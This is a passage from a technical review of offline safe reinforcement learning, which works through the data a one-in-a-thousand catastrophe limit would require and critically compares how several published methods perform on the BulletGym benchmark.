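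DPDL avoids the choice because it returns a single policy that randomises at each step. But J_c is also an average over starting states, and that average can hide the same pattern in any policy. A treatment policy might be safe for 99 types of patient and always harm the hundredth. Drawing again doesn't help a patient of that type. If the log records each patient's type, setting a separate cost and limit for each type would expose the problem.

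### Adding the chance of a misleading log

The bound on J_c itself holds only with probability 1−δ over the draw of the dataset. Take an event that happens at most once per episode, without discounting. If the log is misleading and the bound fails, the learned policy might cause a catastrophe in every episode. The probability of a catastrophe in one episode, over both the log and the episode, is therefore at most

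δ · 1 + (1−δ)(τ+ε) ≤ δ + τ + ε.

With δ = 0.05 and τ + ε = 0.01, this is 0.06, and most of it comes from δ. Reducing τ + ε to 0.001 without changing δ would only lower the total to 0.051.

For M episodes with the same policy, the probability of at least one catastrophe is at most

δ + M(τ+ε).

δ appears only once because all M episodes share one log, so a misleading log affects all of them together. For ten episodes the bound is 0.15, whereas counting δ separately each time would give 0.6. The term M(τ+ε) is a union bound and doesn't require the episodes to be independent. For 100 episodes the total exceeds 1 and the bound is useless. If the episodes are independent once the policy is fixed, 1 − (1−τ−ε)^M can replace M(τ+ε), which brings the bound for 100 episodes down to 0.68.

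The expected number of catastrophes, by contrast, can be as high as M(δ+τ+ε), because a misleading log may lead to failures in every episode. Over 1,000 episodes that is 60, of which 50 come from the 5% chance of a misleading log. As with the bad component, the harm is concentrated in a few cases. An operator with a misleading log could have up to 1,000 failures, but would presumably stop long before that.

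If an operator retrains on a new log every month and deploys each resulting policy, the chance that at least one of the year's twelve bounds fails can be as high as 12δ, which is 0.6 for δ = 0.05.

In most of these theorems, a much smaller δ requires only moderately more data, since n depends on δ only through log(1/δ). Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.0001 raises this logarithm from 3.0 to 9.2, so the required data at most roughly triples. However, δ covers only the chance of an unrepresentative sample, not the chance that a function class lacks the true cost function or that the roads have changed since the log was recorded.

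With discounting, γ^(−H)(τ+ε) replaces τ+ε in all these bounds. For a mixture policy, the bounds for one episode and for M episodes depend only on the average failure probability, so they hold whether the vehicle redraws its component each episode or keeps the same one. The sharper formula with (1−τ−ε)^M also holds in both cases, because keeping the same component cannot raise the chance of at least one failure.

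### Graded costs

The indicator cost is useful because many different outcomes can have the same average graded cost. An average repair bill of $100 per trip could mean a $100 scratch on every trip, or a $1 million crash on one trip in 10,000. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain object that a limit on expected cumulative cost can permit violations in every trajectory. Lu and Yi worry instead that a policy with a small expected cost may still have an appreciable chance of an unsafe trajectory. Both are right, because the limit doesn't separately constrain how often harm occurs or how large it is.

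Markov's inequality also gives a bound here. If the average bill is $100, at most one trip in 10,000 can cost $1 million or more, which is useful if only very large losses matter. For losses of $1,000 or more, it could be as many as one trip in ten.

A user who wants to limit the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds a budget can define a new cost that is 1 at the step where the running total first exceeds the budget and 0 at every other step. As with the flag, the state then has to include the running total. The log must also cover the relevant combinations of state and running total, which is more demanding than covering the states alone.

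Such a limit can be very sensitive to errors because, as Lu and Yi point out, a small error in the model can move probability across the threshold. Suppose that every trip costs exactly $999 in the model and the budget is $1,000. If the true costs are 0.2% higher, the expected cost hardly changes, but the probability of exceeding the budget rises from 0 to 1. An event like falling into a hole has no threshold of this kind, although someone still has to decide what counts as a fall.

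### What the indicator leaves out

An indicator records that an event happened but not how bad it was. If the event is "collision", a dented bumper and a fatal crash both have a cost of 1. A new policy could collide less often but at higher speeds, so that J_c fell while the number of deaths rose. All the main algorithms can handle several constraints, at least after simple changes, so a user can set a limit of 0.01 for any collision and 0.0001 for one that causes serious injury. The second limit is much harder to verify, because the log contains far fewer collisions of that kind.

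The alternative is to give a serious injury a cost of 1,000 in a single constraint. This brings back the exchange rate that a cost limit was supposed to avoid, as well as the ambiguity of graded costs. It also increases the statistical error, since the cost function has to predict values up to 1,000 instead of 1.

The guarantee also covers only the events that somebody labelled. If the recorder detects 80% of crashes, regardless of how they happen, a policy with a recorded failure rate of 0.01 has a true rate of 0.0125, and the user can correct for the difference. The correction fails if detection depends on the type of crash. Suppose the recorder notices frontal impacts but not scrapes along the side. A policy that replaces frontal impacts with scrapes then appears safer, and a learner that looks for low recorded costs will tend to select it. In general,

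Pr(harm) ≤ Pr(labelled harm) + Pr(unlabelled harm),

and the algorithms bound only the first term on the right.

A log may also contain no unsafe examples, for instance because a careful operator always intervened in time. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) studies this case. A regression can then predict a cost of zero for every policy, as in the combination lock. The paper therefore gives the learner a description of the constraint as well as the log. The safety of the result depends partly on the accuracy of this description, which the statistical guarantees discussed so far don't cover.

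Data can also hide failures that happen after an episode's recording stops. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* defines its dataset to mark true endings separately from time limits, because a learner treats the future cost after a true ending as zero. If a hospital's log covers each patient for 30 days and the program treats day 30 as a true ending, deaths that a treatment causes in the second month add nothing to its recorded cost, however many patients the log contains.

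## How much data a one-in-a-thousand limit needs

Suppose that a catastrophe ends the episode and has a cost of 1, and that the user accepts it in at most one episode in a thousand, so τ = 0.001. The number of records needed to show that a policy meets this limit ranges from a few thousand to more than 10^20, depending on where the records come from and which bound the user applies. These figures use round inputs to illustrate how the bounds scale, and they don't predict what a particular system would need.

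### Testing the policy itself

The limit is easiest to check when the user can run the policy. A policy that fails with probability p has probability (1−p)^n of completing n independent episodes without a failure. If p is 0.001 or more, this is at most 0.999^n, which falls to 5% at n = 2,995. About 3,000 episodes without a failure therefore show, with 95% confidence, that J_c(π) ≤ 0.001. In general, n episodes without a failure give an upper bound of ln(1/δ)/n with confidence 1−δ. At δ = 0.05 the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. At δ = 0.001, the test takes about 6,900 episodes.

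A policy has to be much safer than the limit to pass reliably. One that fails in 0.05% of episodes, half the limit, completes 3,000 episodes without a failure only 22% of the time. At a failure rate of 0.01%, it passes 74% of the time. A longer test that tolerates some failures passes safe policies more often. For example, allowing at most 12 failures in 19,400 episodes gives the same confidence, and a policy with a failure rate of 0.05% passes about 82% of the time.

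### Using records from other policies

Now suppose the user has only a log, with n state-action pairs drawn independently from the data distribution μ, and that none of the records shows a failure. Let p be the probability that a record drawn from μ shows one. By the same argument as before, p ≤ ln(1/δ)/n with probability at least 1−δ. The policy π visits each pair at most C^π times as often as μ does, so its cost per step is at most C^π p. Dividing by 1−γ gives

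J_c(π) ≤ C^π ln(1/δ) / ((1−γ)n).

For C^π = 10, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, this bound falls to 0.001 at about 3 million transitions. With γ = 0.99 an episode lasts 100 steps on average, so 3,000 episodes contain 300,000 transitions, and the imperfect coverage (C^π = 10) multiplies this by 10.

The rule uses no critic, so it doesn't rely on assumptions about function classes. It also holds simultaneously for every policy with C^π ≤ 10, because the only random event concerns μ. The user can therefore choose the policy after seeing the log.

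The user has to know a bound on C^π, which depends on which states π visits. Recorded action probabilities help establish this bound only if π differs very little from the logging policy. Suppose episodes last at most 100 steps and π never takes any action more than 1.023 times as often as the logging policy in the same state. Over an episode, these ratios multiply to at most 1.023^100, or about 9.7, so C^π is below 10. Larger changes may also be safe, but this argument doesn't prove it.

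The log also has to contain almost no failures. Three million transitions are about 30,000 episodes, and a logging policy that fails once in 1,000 episodes would produce about 30 failures. To have a 74% chance of producing none, the policy would have to fail only once in 100,000 episodes.

When the log does contain failures, a user who knows the density ratio w(s,a) can weight each failure by it. Suppose the true J_c(π) is 0.0005 and we want the estimate to fall short of it by at most 0.0005, with 95% confidence. Each weighted cost lies between 0 and 10. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only this range, requires about 6 trillion records. But nearly all the weighted costs are zero, and their variance is at most 10 times their mean, or 0.00005. Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance and requires about 16 million records.

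### The general theorems

The informal version of the guarantee by Ko and colleagues bounds the error in cost per step by a multiple of C√(L/n), where L is the logarithm of the combined size of the function classes divided by δ. With a constant of 1, L = 20 and C = 10, the error in J_c falls to 0.001 when

n = C²L / ((1−γ)τ)² = 2×10^13.

This is 6.7 million times as many records as the rule for a clean log requires. The logarithm accounts for a factor of 6.7, because it is 20 instead of 3. The remaining factor of one million is C/((1−γ)τ), which comes from using a bound that shrinks like 1/√n when one that shrinks like 1/n is available. A general theorem has to cover costs with a large variance, such as one that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and 1/√n is the correct rate for them. That rate is far too cautious for a rare event.

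Part of the difference is unavoidable because the two results guarantee different things. The rule certifies a policy after a log turns out to be clean, while the theorem guarantees in advance that an algorithm will find a policy with both low cost and high reward, whatever log it gets.

The value L = 20 is also optimistic. With δ = 0.05, it covers only about 24 million combinations of weights, policies and critics. For a network with a million 16-bit parameters, counting every possible setting gives L ≈ 11 million, which would raise n to about 10^19. Better ways of measuring a network's flexibility may greatly reduce n.

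### Bounds that improve when the cost is small

An algorithm called P-DISCO, by Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Being Distributional*, has an offline guarantee that does take advantage of small costs. It learns the distribution of the future cost instead of only its mean. For each candidate policy and each candidate function, the algorithm adds the recorded cost of a step to a future cost drawn from the function's prediction for the next state. It keeps the functions that give these sums nearly the highest likelihood, and takes the largest expected cost among them as the policy's estimate. It then returns the policy with the smallest estimate. (The printed algorithm returns the one with the largest, which would be right for rewards.)

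The log holds N records for each of H steps, and an episode's total cost lies between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least 1−δ,

J_c(π̂) ≤ J_c(π) + 9H √(C^π J_c(π) β/N) + 30H² C^π β/N

for every candidate policy π, where β is the logarithm of H times the sizes of the policy and function classes, divided by δ. If some well-covered policy never fails, the middle term vanishes and the error shrinks like 1/N.

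The proof relies on a simple inequality. If two distributions on [0, 1] have densities f and g and means p and q, then

|p − q| ≤ √((p+q)D), where D = ∫ (f−g)²/(f+g).

Maximum likelihood keeps D at roughly β/N. When both means are near zero, the difference between them must therefore be much smaller than √(β/N). Squared loss does not guarantee this. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.001 and a critic predicts 0.0001. This error increases expected squared loss by only 0.08%, but expected log loss by 18%. A regression with squared loss can easily lose accuracy on rare failures in order to fit something else slightly better.

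With H = 100, C^π = 10, β = 20 and a comparison policy that never fails, the last term falls to 0.001 at N = 6×10^10 records per step, or 6×10^12 in total. A bound that ignores small costs would have to replace J_c(π) in the middle term by 1, which would make the requirement about 2,700 times as large. The factor 30H² = 300,000 offsets most of the saving from the better rate, and the requirement is still two million times the figure for a clean log.

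The theorem is about minimising cost and has no reward or limit, but the same estimates could handle a limit. P-DISCO's estimate for each policy is an upper bound on its true cost, and the bounds hold for all candidates together. A learner could discard every policy whose estimate exceeds τ and choose the remaining one with the highest pessimistic reward. The chosen policy would meet the limit with no slack and compete with any policy whose cost is below τ by at least the two error terms. This method needs no multipliers, but it requires a search over all policies, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that optimising over such sets of functions is NP-hard.

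The guarantee also assumes distributional Bellman completeness. For every function in the class and every policy, the class must contain the distribution of one step's cost plus the predicted future cost. This is usually a stronger assumption than ordinary Bellman completeness, but the two coincide for a catastrophe that ends the episode, because the total cost is then 0 or 1 and its mean determines its distribution. In that case, maximum likelihood fits probabilities with log loss.

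*Switching the Loss Reduces the Cost in Batch (Offline) Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes that change in fitted Q iteration. The error shrinks at nearly a 1/n rate when the optimal cost is close to zero, and the paper gives an example in which squared loss can't achieve this. The choice of loss matters only if the function class is restricted, because a critic that can assign any value to each state-action pair independently will fit the average of the targets under either loss.

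The later paper *More Benefits of Being Distributional* (Wang, Oertell and colleagues, 2024) gives bounds that scale with the variance of the return and are tighter than small-cost bounds. The improvement matters for graded costs that hardly vary, such as a repair bill that is always close to $100, but it makes almost no difference for a rare catastrophe, because an indicator with mean 0.001 has a variance of 0.000999, which is almost the same as its mean.

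These bounds improve when the cost is small. A bound that improves when the reward is small would give no benefit, because rewriting a cost c as a reward 1 − c, as Ko and colleagues do, turns an average cost of 0.001 into an average reward of 0.999.

The experiments by Wang, Zhou and colleagues used online one-step problems about house prices, insurance risk and image labels, with average costs of about 0.5 or more, so they don't test limits near one in a thousand. Learning the cost distribution gave lower costs than fitting the mean with either squared loss or log loss, although the theory gives similar bounds for distribution learning and log loss. *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests that distributional completeness may not be very restrictive, because distributional methods often perform much better in practice. That performance is weak evidence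 for rare events, since a method can perform well on average and still be wrong about one episode in a thousand.

### The Slater margin is at most the limit

Expected cost can't fall below zero, so a policy's expected cost can be at most τ below the limit. With τ = 0.001, the margin φ is at most 0.001, and the per-step margin φ̄ is at most 0.00001 when γ = 0.99.

This makes the general ceiling on the optimal multiplier, 1/φ̄, at least 100,000. The ceiling enters the error per step in the full theorem by Ko and colleagues, which is about

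C (1/φ̄ + 1/(1−γ)) √(L/n).

If we apply this formula directly to the cost, reducing the error in J_c to 0.001 takes 2×10^23 records. The sharper argument for cost, which divides the loss of reward by the gap between the ceiling and the optimal multiplier, reduces this to about 2×10^13. That argument doesn't improve the bound on the loss of reward itself, and keeping that loss below 1% of the largest possible reward takes 2×10^17 records.

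If a catastrophe can happen only once, the cumulative cost is at most 1, so the value function of r − λc stays within 1/(1−γ) + λ. The sum in the brackets is therefore the right form even though λ is large.

The table shows how the figures change with the limit. It uses C = 10, γ = 0.99, L = 20 and constants of 1 for the general bounds, δ = 0.05 for the clean log, and the largest possible margin.

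| Limit τ | Clean log, J_c ≤ τ | General bound, error in J_c of τ | General bound, 1% loss of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 300,000 | 2×10^11 | 2×10^15 |
| 0.001 | 3 million | 2×10^13 | 2×10^17 |
| 0.0001 | 30 million | 2×10^15 | 2×10^19 |

A limit ten times as strict requires ten times as many records if the log is clean, but a hundred times as many under either general bound. DPDL has the same problem, because its sample size grows as 1/φ̄². The formula that Chen and colleagues prove gives about 2×10^21 records for 10 states, one constraint, ψ = 10 and a 1% loss of reward, with the same L and a constant of 1.

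The ceiling 1/φ̄ can be much higher than the optimal multiplier. In the example with two delivery routes, dividing both failure rates and the limit by ten gives the safe route a failure probability of 0.0002 and the short one 0.005. The best policy still takes the short route one time in six, but λ* rises from 8.3 to 83. The margin is 0.0008, so the general ceiling is 1,250. A user who knows that the safe route already earns 0.6 out of a possible 1 can lower the ceiling to 0.4/0.0008 = 500. This reduces the required data by a factor of about six, because the requirement grows with the square of the ceiling.

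Loosening the limit to guarantee a margin of 0.01 is a minor concession when the limit is 0.2, but it would raise a limit of 0.001 to 0.011. Separately, zero violation is impossible to guarantee when there is no margin at all.

### Actions that nobody has tried

More data of the same kind would eventually meet any of these requirements, unless the dangerous action never appears in the log. Suppose a third route goes over a closed bridge where every crossing fails, and every driver avoids it. Then μ gives the bridge a probability of zero, and C^π is infinite for any policy that crosses it. More trips by the same drivers would add no information about the bridge, because none of them would cross it.

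If one driver in 100,000 crossed, the coefficient of "always bridge" would be 100,000 instead of infinite, and a large enough log would include the failures.

In a finite problem, an algorithm that is pessimistic or stays close to the data will largely avoid untried actions. PEDI gives an unrecorded crossing the highest possible cost, so it uses the bridge at most as often as the limit would allow if every crossing failed. DPDL's caps on departures from the log almost rule out an unrecorded crossing. With φ̄ = 0.00001, γ = 0.99 and a 1% loss of reward, the occupancy measure that DPDL computes contains at most 5×10^(−10) expected visits to all unrecorded state-action pairs together.

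With function approximation, the reply depends on whether the features distinguish the new action from those in the log. Suppose the features describe a route only by its length and speed limit, and the bridge is average in both. PEDI's margin depends on how well the log covers those features, so the bridge gets a small margin, as a familiar road would. This is correct if the failure rate is linear in length and speed. If it isn't, the margin is far too small and the certificate is false.

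PDOCRL's critic searches for the highest cost consistent with the records, so it can reject the bridge if the function class includes a function that assigns the bridge a high cost. If every function in the class treats the bridge like the other roads, the theorem no longer applies, and it is impossible to detect the problem from the log.

A policy must also stay close to the data very precisely when the limit is this small. A neural network that chooses among discrete actions usually gives each one a positive probability. If a policy takes a fatal action with a probability of 0.01% at every step, the chance of taking it at least once in 100 steps is about 1%, ten times the limit. To meet the limit, that probability has to be below 0.001% per step, even if the policy's other actions are all safe. Blocking untried actions altogether would avoid this problem, provided the program can recognise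 them.

Finally, avoiding untried actions is useful only if the recorded ones are safe enough. If every treatment in a hospital's log has a fatality rate of at least 1%, no policy that uses only those treatments can meet a limit of 0.1%. A safer treatment may exist, but the log has no data to show that it is safer.

### A small error in the critic

More data also can't fix a function class that doesn't quite contain the true cost function. Suppose the best critic in the class underestimates J_c(π) by 0.01. Even with unlimited data, a policy that appears to meet the limit of 0.001 may have a true cost of 0.011. If the user knows about the error and adds 0.01 to every estimate, no policy passes, not even one that never fails.

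An error of 0.01 is easy to reach over many steps. For any critic g,

E[g(s_0, π)] − J_c(π) = 1/(1−γ) · E_π[ g(s,a) − c − γg(s',π) ],

where E_π averages over the occupancy measure of π. With γ = 0.99, a critic that is off by only 0.0001 at every step, always in the same direction, is off by 0.01 in total. To keep the total below 0.001, the average error per step has to be below 0.00001. If the user can measure errors only on the log and C^π = 10, their root mean square has to be below about 0.000003 to guarantee this.

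The bound by Le and colleagues includes a term for the error from an incomplete function class. With γ = 0.99 and β = 10, that term stays below 0.001 only if the one-step error d is below 1.6×10^(−7). Ko and colleagues assume that the class is exactly right, so their theorem has no such term. We can add one. If the closest function in the class differs from the required critic by up to a, and the weights on the logged data average 1, their Lagrangian can shift by up to 2a per step, or 200a in cumulative terms for γ = 0.99.

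A larger function class can reduce the error, but it increases L and therefore the amount of data required. Having the critic predict log-odds instead of probabilities may also help. An error of 0.1 in the log-odds changes a predicted rate of 0.001 to about 0.0011, which is harmless. Errors still accumulate, but relative errors of 0.1% in each of 100 steps add up to only about 10% of the cost, or 0.0001 here.

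Density ratios have the same advantage. If every weight is 10% too low, the estimated cost is also 10% too low, so a cost of 0.001 is estimated as 0.0009. The error from a wrong weight depends on how often failures occur in the log, whereas a critic can be wrong by 0.01 about an event that almost never happens. But if the log contains no failures, the estimate is zero whatever the weights are, and the user again needs a bound on C^π to conclude anything about the policy.

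## What trained agents do on the BulletGym benchmark

The general theorems require far more data than any real log contains, but researchers still train neural versions of these algorithms on ordinary logs and measure the cost of the resulting policies in a simulator. Many use the BulletGym benchmark, so their results are roughly comparable.

### Eight tasks and their datasets

*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced DSRL, a collection of datasets with both rewards and costs, because the usual offline benchmarks tested only a policy's reward. According to *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), DSRL has 38 tasks in three families of simulated environments. One family, BulletGym, runs on the PyBullet physics engine and has four agents: a ball, a car, a drone and a legged robot called an ant. Each agent has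 two tasks. In Run, it earns reward for moving quickly between two boundaries and incurs a cost when it breaks a speed or position limit. In Circle, it earns reward for following a circular path and incurs a cost when it leaves a safe region.

For each task, the DSRL dataset combines episodes from several expert policies trained under different cost limits, so it contains skilled behaviour at many levels of cost. Hospitals and vehicle fleets would rarely have data with such good coverage.

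Normalised cost is a policy's average total cost per episode divided by the limit, so a score of 1 means the average cost equals the limit. Normalised reward rescales the average total reward so that 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest totals recorded for the task. A policy that averages less than the lowest recorded total has a normalised reward below 0.

### The reward that PDOCRL gives up

Ko and colleagues tested PDOCRL, their linear-programming method for partial coverage, on all eight tasks. They used cost limits of 20, 40 and 80 with three random seeds each, for nine policies per task. In the main text, they report running every policy for 20 episodes, but in the appendix they give 10 episodes for PDOCRL and 20 for the other methods. If the appendix is correct, PDOCRL's scores come from 90 episodes per task instead of 180. They took the other methods' scores from the DSRL paper.

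| Method | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all trajectories | 0.64 | 3.36 |
| Imitation of safe trajectories | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Constrained decision transformer | 0.68 | 1.04 |
| BCQ with a multiplier | 0.74 | 3.11 |
| BEAR with a multiplier | 0.48 | 3.80 |
| CPQ | 0.33 | 1.12 |
| COptiDICE | 0.55 | 2.55 |
| PDOCRL | 0.30 | 0.30 |

PDOCRL is the only method here with an average cost below 1 in every task, but it also has the lowest average reward. It does well on the four ball and car tasks, with an average reward of 0.63 and an average cost of 0.32. It has hardly learned anything on the drone and ant tasks, where its rewards are 0.10 and −0.26 for the drone and 0.03 and 0.00 for the ant. The ant's cost is 0.00 in both tasks, probably because it barely moves.

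Imitation of safe trajectories is a much simpler method that discards every logged episode whose cost is over the limit and trains a network to copy the rest. Its average reward is 0.52, and it exceeds the limit in only two tasks, by 46% for the running ball and 9% for the running ant. It works because the log contains many expert episodes, and because cost builds up over many steps, so an episode's total cost is good evidence about the policy that produced it.

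The total is much less informative for a rare catastrophe. Suppose again that drivers took the short route on half of 1,000 trips and so failed on 2.6% of all trips. Discarding the failed trips leaves about 475 on the short route and 499 on the safe one, and a policy that copies the remaining trips still fails 2.5% of the time.

The constrained decision transformer is a sequence model that predicts actions from the recent history and from a target reward and cost. It earns more than twice as much reward as PDOCRL and stays within the cost limit in five tasks. In the other three, it exceeds the limit by 7%, 16% and 78%. A user who can tolerate small violations might reasonably prefer it.

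### How COptiDICE and CPQ work

COptiDICE (Lee and colleagues, 2022) is the older method most similar to PDOCRL. It also searches for density ratios w(s,a) that satisfy the flow equations and the cost limit, but it adds a penalty for ratios far from 1. With a squared penalty of strength α, the best ratio for given multipliers is w = max(0, 1 + e/α), where e is the average of r − λc + γV(s') − V(s) over next states, so only V and λ have to be trained. To avoid underestimating the cost, COptiDICE uses the highest average cost among reweightings of the data close to the chosen one. Finally, it trains a policy to imitate the log, weighting each logged action by its w. On BulletGym, its cost averages 2.55 times the limit. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes its poor results to inaccurate density ratios.

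Constraints-penalised Q-learning (CPQ), by Xu, Zhan and Zhu (also 2022), uses critics instead of density ratios. It treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe. A generative model of the log identifies actions unlike those recorded in similar states, and CPQ trains its cost critic to assign them higher costs. The reward critic counts future reward only when the next action's estimated cost is within the limit, and the policy maximises reward over actions that pass the same check. If no action passes in some state, all reward beyond that state counts as zero, which can leave the policy with nothing to learn from. With the ant, CPQ does about as badly as PDOCRL, earning 0.03 and 0.00, yet it exceeds the limit in several other tasks.

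### Violations behind an average below 1

Each PDOCRL score is an average over three cost limits, so it can hide a violation. For example, a policy whose cost is always 30 would score 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 under limits of 20, 40 and 80. Its average would be 0.875, even though its cost exceeds the strictest limit by 50%.

If the reported spreads are standard deviations over the nine policies, some policies violated their cost limits. PDOCRL's cost on the running drone is 0.84 ± 1.01, where 1 is the limit. Costs can't be negative, so at least one policy must have had a cost of about 1.9 times its limit or more. On the running ball, the cost is 0.86 ± 0.82, so at least one policy must have reached about 1.5 times its limit. The standard error for the drone is about 0.34, so the data can't establish that the average cost is below the limit.

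### The ablation on policy extraction

PDOCRL avoids policy extraction. To test whether this matters, Ko and colleagues compared it with a variant that learns the density ratios first and then extracts the policy. The variant had an average reward of −0.22 and an average cost of 1.96, and it exceeded the cost limit in five tasks.

This is weaker evidence than the gap suggests. The variant's reward was negative in five tasks, meaning it did worse than the lowest total on the scale, and it often broke the limit too. COptiDICE also has an extraction step and earns 0.55, so extraction alone is unlikely to explain rewards this low. The variant may have been badly tuned, or its ratios may have been wrong before extraction. With the running ant, it did better than PDOCRL, earning 0.21 at a cost of 0.01.

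### From the theorem to the program

The program Ko and colleagues tested differs from the algorithm in their theorem in almost every component. The theorem covers a mixture of the policies from all rounds, but the program returns only the last policy, which in the two-route example can be "always short". The algorithm finds the best critic in each round, whereas the program updates the critic, weights, policy and multiplier together, one gradient step at a time. The program also replaces the starting state with an average over logged states, which changes the problem it solves.

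The weights stay between 0 and 10, which amounts to assuming that the log covers an optimal policy with a coefficient of at most 10. Nobody checked this assumption. The experiments also use a Slater margin of 1.0. In the theorem's units, costs lie between 0 and 1 per step, so a margin of 1 is possible only if the limit is so high that no policy can exceed it.

The printed training objective subtracts λC, where C is the limit, but the Lagrangian for a cost limit adds λ times the limit per step. As printed, the formula would make λ rise at every step, however low the cost was. The minus sign is probably a mistake carried over from constraints written as lower bounds. If the code had the same error, that would help explain the very cautious policies.

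Theorems about the discounted cost also don't directly cover these scores, which use totals over whole episodes.

### Online optimisation with a ceiling on the multiplier

*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (October 2025) presents O3SRL, which can use any existing offline method for unconstrained problems. In each round, O3SRL runs that method on the combined reward r − λc and then updates λ. In the practical version, the bandit algorithm EXP3 chooses λ from a few possible values.

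The paper proves that the average over all rounds is an approximate saddle point. With K values of λ and T rounds, the error is on the order of the offline method's error plus √(K/T) + 1/K. The proof assumes that the offline method also returns an unbiased estimate of its policy's value, so the guarantee still depends on off-policy evaluation even though O3SRL doesn't perform it as a separate step.

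An approximate saddle point bounds the cost only if the ceiling B on λ is above the optimal multiplier λ*. In that case, by the argument used for the earlier algorithms, an error of ε allows a violation of at most 2ε/(B − λ*). The paper claims that restricting λ to a bounded range changes nothing, and that λ = 1 works whenever λ* is positive. The two routes are a counterexample. With a ceiling of 5, the value in the paper's main experiments, the penalty for the short route's extra risk is 5 × 0.048 = 0.24, which is less than its extra reward of 0.4, so the saddle point is "always short". A ceiling of 5 may be enough on BulletGym, where rewards and costs have other scales, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

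The tests used a strict cost limit of 5, three seeds and 20 episodes per policy. O3SRL was the only method with an average cost below 1 in all eight tasks, and its reward averaged 0.51. COptiDICE had a higher average reward, about 0.55, but its cost averaged nearly nine times the limit. The tested program takes only ten gradient steps per round and again returns the last policy.

Its score for the running drone is 0.68 ± 1.18 over three seeds. Because scores can't be negative, the three must be close to 2.04, 0 and 0. One of the three policies therefore had a cost of about twice the limit, although the task counts as safe.

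### Safety first, then reward

LexiSafe (February 2026) trains one network in two alternating phases. The cost phase makes logged actions with a low estimated cost more likely, and the reward phase does the same for logged actions whose estimated reward is high after subtracting a penalty for cost. Theorem 1 bounds the expected cost of the policy that minimises cost, and Theorem 2 bounds the final policy's loss of reward. The paper combines the two bounds into one sample size for "a safe optimal policy", but neither theorem bounds the cost of the final policy, which the user would deploy.

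The bound for the cost-minimising policy also has problems. Yang and colleagues assume full coverage and a function class that contains every policy's value function, and conclude that the learned critic is accurate at every state-action pair. Foster and colleagues proved that these assumptions are not enough, even when real policies generated the logs. Yang and colleagues' proof goes wrong where it bounds the largest error at any pair by the average error over the log, because a rare pair can have a huge error that hardly affects the average.

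Yang and colleagues trained five policies per task and ran 250 episodes. LexiSafe stayed within the limit in all seven BulletGym tasks they report, with an average reward of 0.61 and an average cost of 0.50. They left out the running drone, where PDOCRL and O3SRL both had their widest spreads in cost.

### A budget that moves with the state

Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, give the policy a budget δ that changes during the episode. Their method, BCRL, first ignores the reward and estimates the lowest expected future cost that any policy could achieve, V*(s) from a state and Q*(s,a) after an action. The policy may then take only actions with Q*(s,a) ≤ δ. After each step the budget becomes

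δ' = V*(s') + (δ − Q*(s,a))/γ.

By Theorem 3.8, if some policy satisfies J_c(π) ≤ τ, then every policy that follows this rule does too. An allowed action makes the last term nonnegative, so δ' is at least V*(s') and the next state also has an allowed action. Since Q*(s,a) is the immediate cost c plus γ times the average of V*(s'), the average of δ' is (δ − c)/γ. The expected discounted budget therefore falls at each step by that step's expected discounted cost. The budget starts at τ and never becomes negative, so the total expected discounted cost can't exceed τ.

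This needs no multiplier or mixture policy, but the rule can be too strict. In the example with two routes, the budget is 0.01 and the short route has an expected cost of 0.05, so BCRL never takes it and earns 0.6 instead of 0.667. The theorem also requires the exact values of V* and Q*, but the program learns them from the log and leaves no margin for error. The program trains on logged actions paired with budgets large enough to allow them, and relies on the policy to stay close to these examples instead of blocking forbidden actions.

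In March 2026, Brahmanage and Kumar reported an average reward of 0.58 and an average cost of 0.67 on BulletGym, with costs below the limit of 1 on every task. Some costs were very close to the limit, such as 0.98 ± 0.72 for the running car, so individual policies must have exceeded it.

| Method | Tasks | Episodes per task | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDOCRL | 8 | 90 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
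| O3SRL, limit of 5 | 8 | 60 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| LexiSafe | 7 | 250 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| BCRL | 8 | 180 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

Small differences between the costs reported in different papers mean little, because the reported cost of the same method can vary from paper to paper. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced LSPC, which two other papers use as a baseline. On the circling-car task, Yang and colleagues report a cost of 0.04 for LSPC, while Brahmanage and Kumar report 1.88.

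### Judging each state by its feasibility

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) replaces the limit on total cost with a test of whether each state is feasible, meaning that some policy can avoid every future violation from there. Its method, FOCAL, trains a generative model of the logged actions and shifts these actions towards higher reward where the state seems feasible, and towards smaller violations where it doesn't. When the policy runs, it samples from a narrower range of actions in states that seem close to a violation.

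The FOCAL paper proves that critic errors can increase the variance of policy updates exponentially under a common alternative, but only linearly under FOCAL. This result concerns training stability and doesn't bound J_c. The paper also reports that FOCAL met the cost limits on every DSRL task tested, with rewards that matched or exceeded those of other methods.

When outcomes are random, the learned test limits the probability of a violation. Keswani and colleagues assign −1 to a state without a cost and 25 to a state with one, and the regression averages over next states. With a discount factor close to 1, the hazard value of an action is then about 26p − 1, where p is the probability of ever reaching a violation. An action counts as feasible if this value is at most zero, so p can be at most 1/26, or about 3.8%. The safe route passes and the short route fails. The constant 25 determines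 this cut-off, which would be the same even if the user could accept only one failure in a thousand.

### What a score below 1 can show

BulletGym measures average cost, and its usual limits of 20, 40 and 80 are so far above 1 that a policy can take unsafe steps in every episode and still meet them.

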